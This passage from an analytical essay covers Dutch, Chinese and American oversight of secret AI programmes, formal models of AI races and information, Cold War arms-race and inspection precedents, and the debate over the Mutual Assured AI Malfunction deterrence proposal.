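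People in Europe can also bring complaints about national security surveillance to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In 2021, in *Big Brother Watch*, the court found that Britain's former system of mass interception had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. It said that such surveillance needs independent approval at the start and supervision throughout. The case took almost eight years, and Britain had replaced the law by the time of the ruling.

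### A stronger model, and hardly any

The Netherlands comes closer to what Deeks wants. Its intelligence services, one civilian and one military, need a minister's permission to hack a computer or tap an internet cable. A three-member commission, the TIB, most of whose members must be former judges, then checks whether the permission is lawful. If the TIB rules that it isn't, the service cannot go ahead. A second body, the CTIVD, has direct access to the services' systems and staff. It publishes reports on its findings, except for the secret parts, which go to parliament in an annex.

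These bodies have made the services act against their wishes. In 2022 the CTIVD upheld a complaint by Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, and ordered the services to destroy five large datasets, mostly about people who were of no interest to them. Once the datasets were destroyed, the services could no longer train AI models on them. The same year the CTIVD reported on commercial tools that search open sources automatically, and called for better legal safeguards.

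Dutch oversight has limits. A temporary law in force since July 2024 moved some checks from the TIB to the CTIVD, so that they happen during an operation instead of before it. The law also allows the government to appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, had resigned over the plan in 2022 because he thought it would take away much of his role. Supporters answered that a hacking operation changes too fast for a permission written weeks earlier. The same is true of a model that an agency keeps retraining. Both bodies oversee intelligence services, so if the Dutch air force used AI to choose targets, its work would mostly fall outside their remit.

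China has little comparable oversight. The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, and no independent court, auditor or parliamentary committee publishes findings on its secret programmes. The National Intelligence Law lets citizens report officers who abuse their powers, but those reports go to the authorities themselves. Internal inspections exist and can be harsh. In July 2023 the PLA's procurement department asked the public for tips about corruption going back to 2017. Such inspectors might catch a general who took a bribe for a faulty AI system, but they have no duty to tell outsiders whether the system was lawful or whom it harmed.

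### Which remedies have worked

Unclassified summaries have the best record. Since 2015 American law has required officials to review the surveillance court's important opinions for release. The redacted versions have let outsiders see when agencies broke the rules. Patel points out that the government once treated all of this as too secret to discuss. The law would have to require summaries of AI programmes too, because officials usually disclose less when they have a choice. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a pilot that uses AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Software trained on past declassification decisions could speed up releases, but if officials classified too much in the past, it could learn to do the same.

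Congress has tried using technical staff on a small scale. The Senate Intelligence Committee has had a group of outside technical advisers since the 1990s, and since 2021 each senator has been allowed one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence, but that aide usually covers every secret subject. Deeks's joint committee would partly replace the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert body that Congress closed in 1995 to save money. Cleared engineers would help most with the problem Patel identified, that overseers can receive a test report without understanding it.

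Independent testing also takes place inside the classified system. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work before troops get them, and sends Congress reports that include classified results. Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025. A year later, GAO warned that the push to deliver weapons faster could exceed the testers' capacity, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). AI makes the shortage worse, because a supplier can replace the model inside a weapon every few months and each new version needs new tests. Of the four remedies, I would restore independent testing first if the aim were to catch faulty systems, since every other overseer depends on somebody having measured the errors.

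Incident reports to Congress have only partial precedents. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 48 hours about certain offensive cyber operations, and a 2024 law requires yearly reports until 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys. Neither rule covers the more common case in which software recommends a target and a person agrees. A workable rule could ignore routine mistakes and require a report when a system contributed to a civilian's death or detention, or when its error rate in use rose well above the rate in testing. The military would then have to record which strikes involved AI, and with those records somebody could have answered the question that Bloomberg put to Amodei.

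## Formal models and Cold War cases: does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

A government that hides a military AI project from its own legislators usually hides it from rival governments too. This secrecy may make a race more dangerous, because rivals who fear that they are losing may rush their own work. Researchers have studied the problem with formal models, which work out what rivals would do under stated assumptions. One of the earliest for AI found that a race can also become more dangerous when each side knows how far the other has got.

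### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is

score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Safety is also the probability that the winner's AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone.

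A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader, ahead by d, wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will not try to overtake as long as

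s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The laggard could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as it gets by losing (0.4 × 0.5). At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe, while a lead of 0.05 would leave a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

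Armstrong and his colleagues compared this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which it does not know even that. Capabilities are random numbers between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
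|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

According to the paper's summary, danger rises the more the teams know about each other. The last row is an exception, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the text that open information can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters less. Ignorance is safest in all four rows, but a government with a large research programme cannot easily avoid learning how good that programme is.

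A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low, and it then wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, two very capable teams can discover that they are nearly equal, and both cut back on safety. This is more likely with more teams, because the average gap between the best and the second best is half as large with five teams as with two.

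### Adding luck

In this model the smallest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If one state's score is ahead by g, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × g))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

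When luck matters a great deal, a state gains little by cutting safety, even against a close rival. Open information then does more good than harm, because states that are far apart learn this and compete less. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with enmity at 0.9, open information is safer than private information until m, which rises as luck matters less, reaches about 6. Above that, open information is more dangerous.

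Nobody knows the value of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it rises as a project nears its goal. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the work was becoming secret, fast and expensive. If AI follows the same course, openness would help early in the race and do harm near the end. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster, which by their reasoning weakens the case for openness.

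The models also differ on the effect of large gaps. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a big lead always makes the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a larger gap increases the danger when the two sides are bitter enemies. A state that expects to lose badly may use a technology before it is safe.

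### Races against rivals who were not there

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, began as a race against Germany. The Americans knew that German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but not how far they had got since. In late 1943 the army set up a team of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read a leading German physicist's papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. The Americans had kept racing for two years after Germany largely dropped out in 1942, when German officials decided that a bomb would come too late for the war.

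According to the model, this news should have let the Americans slow down and take more care. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned, but the project carried on at full speed and tested a bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer that the United States would not need to use its bomb now, and the officer replied that if the country had one, it would use it. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Real projects acquire additional purposes like these, but the model assumes that teams hurry only to beat each other.

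The information might have mattered more if it had come earlier. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to support fission research in 1939. He told Newsweek in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and American politicians argued over a "missile gap". In August 1960, the United States recovered film from Corona, its first successful spy satellite. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union had four missiles and the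 United States had 40.

They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by proving how few missiles it had. That is plausible for the late 1950s. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them built after satellites had shown how few the Soviet Union had. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that period, said in 1967 that the country would have needed fewer with better information about what the Soviet Union planned to build, which satellites could not provide.

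The news did not calm the side that was behind, either. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced in a speech that the United States was far ahead. The next year Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. The episode fits *Safety Not Guaranteed* better than *Racing to the Precipice*, though Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion.

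Emery-Xu and colleagues' example of secrecy preventing a race is less convincing. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs by 1990 without provoking its neighbours to build their own. But none of its neighbours could have built one, and the secret was only partly kept. In 1977 the Soviet Union spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert by satellite, and South Africa abandoned a planned test there under American and Soviet pressure.

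### How rivals react to news

Developers can reveal their progress by warning that a model is dangerous. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), by Haotian Ding of Renmin University in Beijing (not the former Google engineer), studies a laboratory that has proof its model is dangerous. A public warning lets others repair their systems, but a rival may also infer from it that the laboratory has made progress. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 had both effects, since only a very capable model could have found so many software flaws.

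In Ding's model, advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often than others because they lose most if the rival speeds up. An official reward for warnings would persuade more of them to warn, but the rival would then respond to a larger share of the warnings. Over part of the model's range, doubling a laboratory's total benefit from warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so the number of accelerations quadruples. A confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem would reduce the rival's response to each public warning. This is an argument for the private route OpenAI and Anthropic took with their cryptographic findings.

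Ding could not establish whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but he has a better example from mathematics. OpenAI says it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race by repeatedly choosing between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference.

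They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, with odds about 80 per cent higher in one version of the analysis. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker, because the effect of being ahead or behind was barely statistically significant in one version and not significant in another. All the players could follow the race, so the experiment does not show how they would have behaved without knowing their opponent's progress.

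### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals could also agree to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such an agreement must let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could use what it learns to attack or to win the arms race. Suppose one state will sign only if inspections would catch at least 80 per cent of violations, but any inspection that catches more than 60 per cent would expose the other state's defences. No level of inspection would then satisfy both.

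Iraq in the 1990s was such a case. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that had concealed the weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003.

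Agreements are easier to reach when states can check them from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards. They could not agree on aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, before satellites were good enough to check one, but signed SALT I eight years later.

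The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to verify because the missiles were mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The two sides settled on less intrusive inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

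AI is more like aircraft than battleships because it also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states want to limit such a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. An inspector who could see everything in a data centre might find a military project, but would also see customers' data and the weights of unreleased models. An inspector who copied those weights would have the model itself, whereas one in a missile factory could at most learn how to build a missile.

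The sensor of 1987 is therefore a better precedent than the open inspection. An AI version would check only one thing, such as whether a group of chips was carrying out a large training run. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that research on such tools may be suitable for the United States and China to do together. American and Soviet scientists did similar joint work in 1988, when they measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites to see whether their instruments could verify a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner could plant a back door in equipment that the two sides build together.

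The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

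Western agencies learned the programme's real size only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and answered questions evasively. The visitors left very suspicious but without proof. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed the following year.

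Soviet biological weapons scientists were also racing a rival that had stopped. Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe it. The United States had no inspection system that could have convinced them.

### Spying as a way to keep the peace

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using mutual spying to deter states from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. A state that got superintelligence first might dominate all the others, so rivals would watch its project and sabotage it before it succeeded. They might start with covert cyberattacks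 and, if those failed, eventually strike data centres. If every state expected this, none should make the attempt. The three call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

This lets the laggard damage the leader's project instead of cutting its own safety, an option it lacks in the race models. But first it has to know what the leader is doing.

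The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to superintelligence deterrence, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states may misjudge a rival's progress. Agencies can watch chips and data centres, but a new training method may matter more, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised many American officials. A state might miss a breakthrough, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for a rush to build superintelligence and attack it.

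High stakes make false alarms likelier. Suppose that a state thinks domination by a rival would be 20 times as costly as the conflict a strike would start, and that a strike would certainly work. It should then attack once it sees a probability of

1 ÷ 20 = 5 per cent

that the rival is about to succeed. If its estimates are accurate, 19 out of 20 strikes at that level of suspicion would hit a project that was not about to succeed.

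Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They think talks, inspections and a clear sequence of steps before any major attack would reduce the dangers. They are right that states will spy on and threaten each other's projects whatever anyone proposes. But the measures that would make this situation stable need the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman found rivals usually refuse.

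Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. They answer that the threat of sabotage would still slow the state down, because it would have to spend money on protection. This is a much weaker claim than saying the threat would deter it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that a lead of a few months would bring dominance. If it would not, states have less reason to sabotage each other's projects.

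The proposal also fits badly with efforts to protect AI laboratories. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but poor enough for rival states to look in and interfere. The former officials who asked Congress in July 2026 for better counterintelligence at the laboratories wanted to keep those states out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that developers may learn to block cyberattacks reliably with AI's help, in which case a rival that wanted to stop a project would have to consider missiles much sooner. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country's AI industry resilient enough that rivals gain little by attacking it, which is nearly the reverse of MAIM.

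Little historical evidence suggests that spying on a rival's project restrains a race. Soviet agents reported on British and American atomic research from 1941, and in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Moscow learned from the reports how far the Americans had got, but the reports also sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two, according to an estimate that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after the United States had openly used one to destroy Hiroshima.

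The Americans knew far less about the Soviet project. In July 1949 the CIA thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested their first that August, and the United States learned of it from radioactive dust collected by one of its aircraft over the Pacific. Four months after announcing the discovery, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. This is roughly what *Racing to the Precipice* predicts when a leader finds its lead has nearly gone.

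### What carries over to AI

States can overestimate a rival and race in response as easily in AI as in missiles or biological weapons. If an American agency overestimated a secret Chinese project, the government might pay for data centres and weapons, then be reluctant to cancel them when better information arrived, as it was with missiles in 1961.

A count of chips is less informative than a count of missiles, because two developers with the same chips can produce very different models, whereas any fifty missiles of one type are about equally dangerous. Soviet engineers with Fuchs's description of the bomb still had to build reactors and make plutonium, which took them four years. A state that steals model weights can skip that kind of work if it has the chips to run them. It is therefore much harder to tell whether a state is spying on a rival for reassurance or to catch up, and the rival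 has more reason to treat the spying as theft.

American officials can test the models that Chinese laboratories publish, which they could not do with Soviet warheads. For released models, the two rivals know that they are only months apart, which is close to the open case in the theory. Unreleased and military models are closer to the private case.

AI development also lacks the single finish line of the formal models. A developer that loses one round can release a better product within months, which should make cutting corners less tempting, unless one side expects to reach superintelligence first and keep its lead for good. In those models, whoever learns about the rival also decides how careful to be, whereas in the United States an intelligence agency gathers the information and companies decide how long to test their systems. The CIA's reported briefings would give some of those companies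 news of Chinese progress as they make that decision.

The race models deal with knowledge of a rival's capability, but a developer under pressure might learn more from how carefully the rival is working. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people were more likely to switch to safe play after their opponent had played safely. If an intelligence agency found that a Chinese laboratory was delaying a model for three months of safety tests, telling American companies could give them a reason to do the same.
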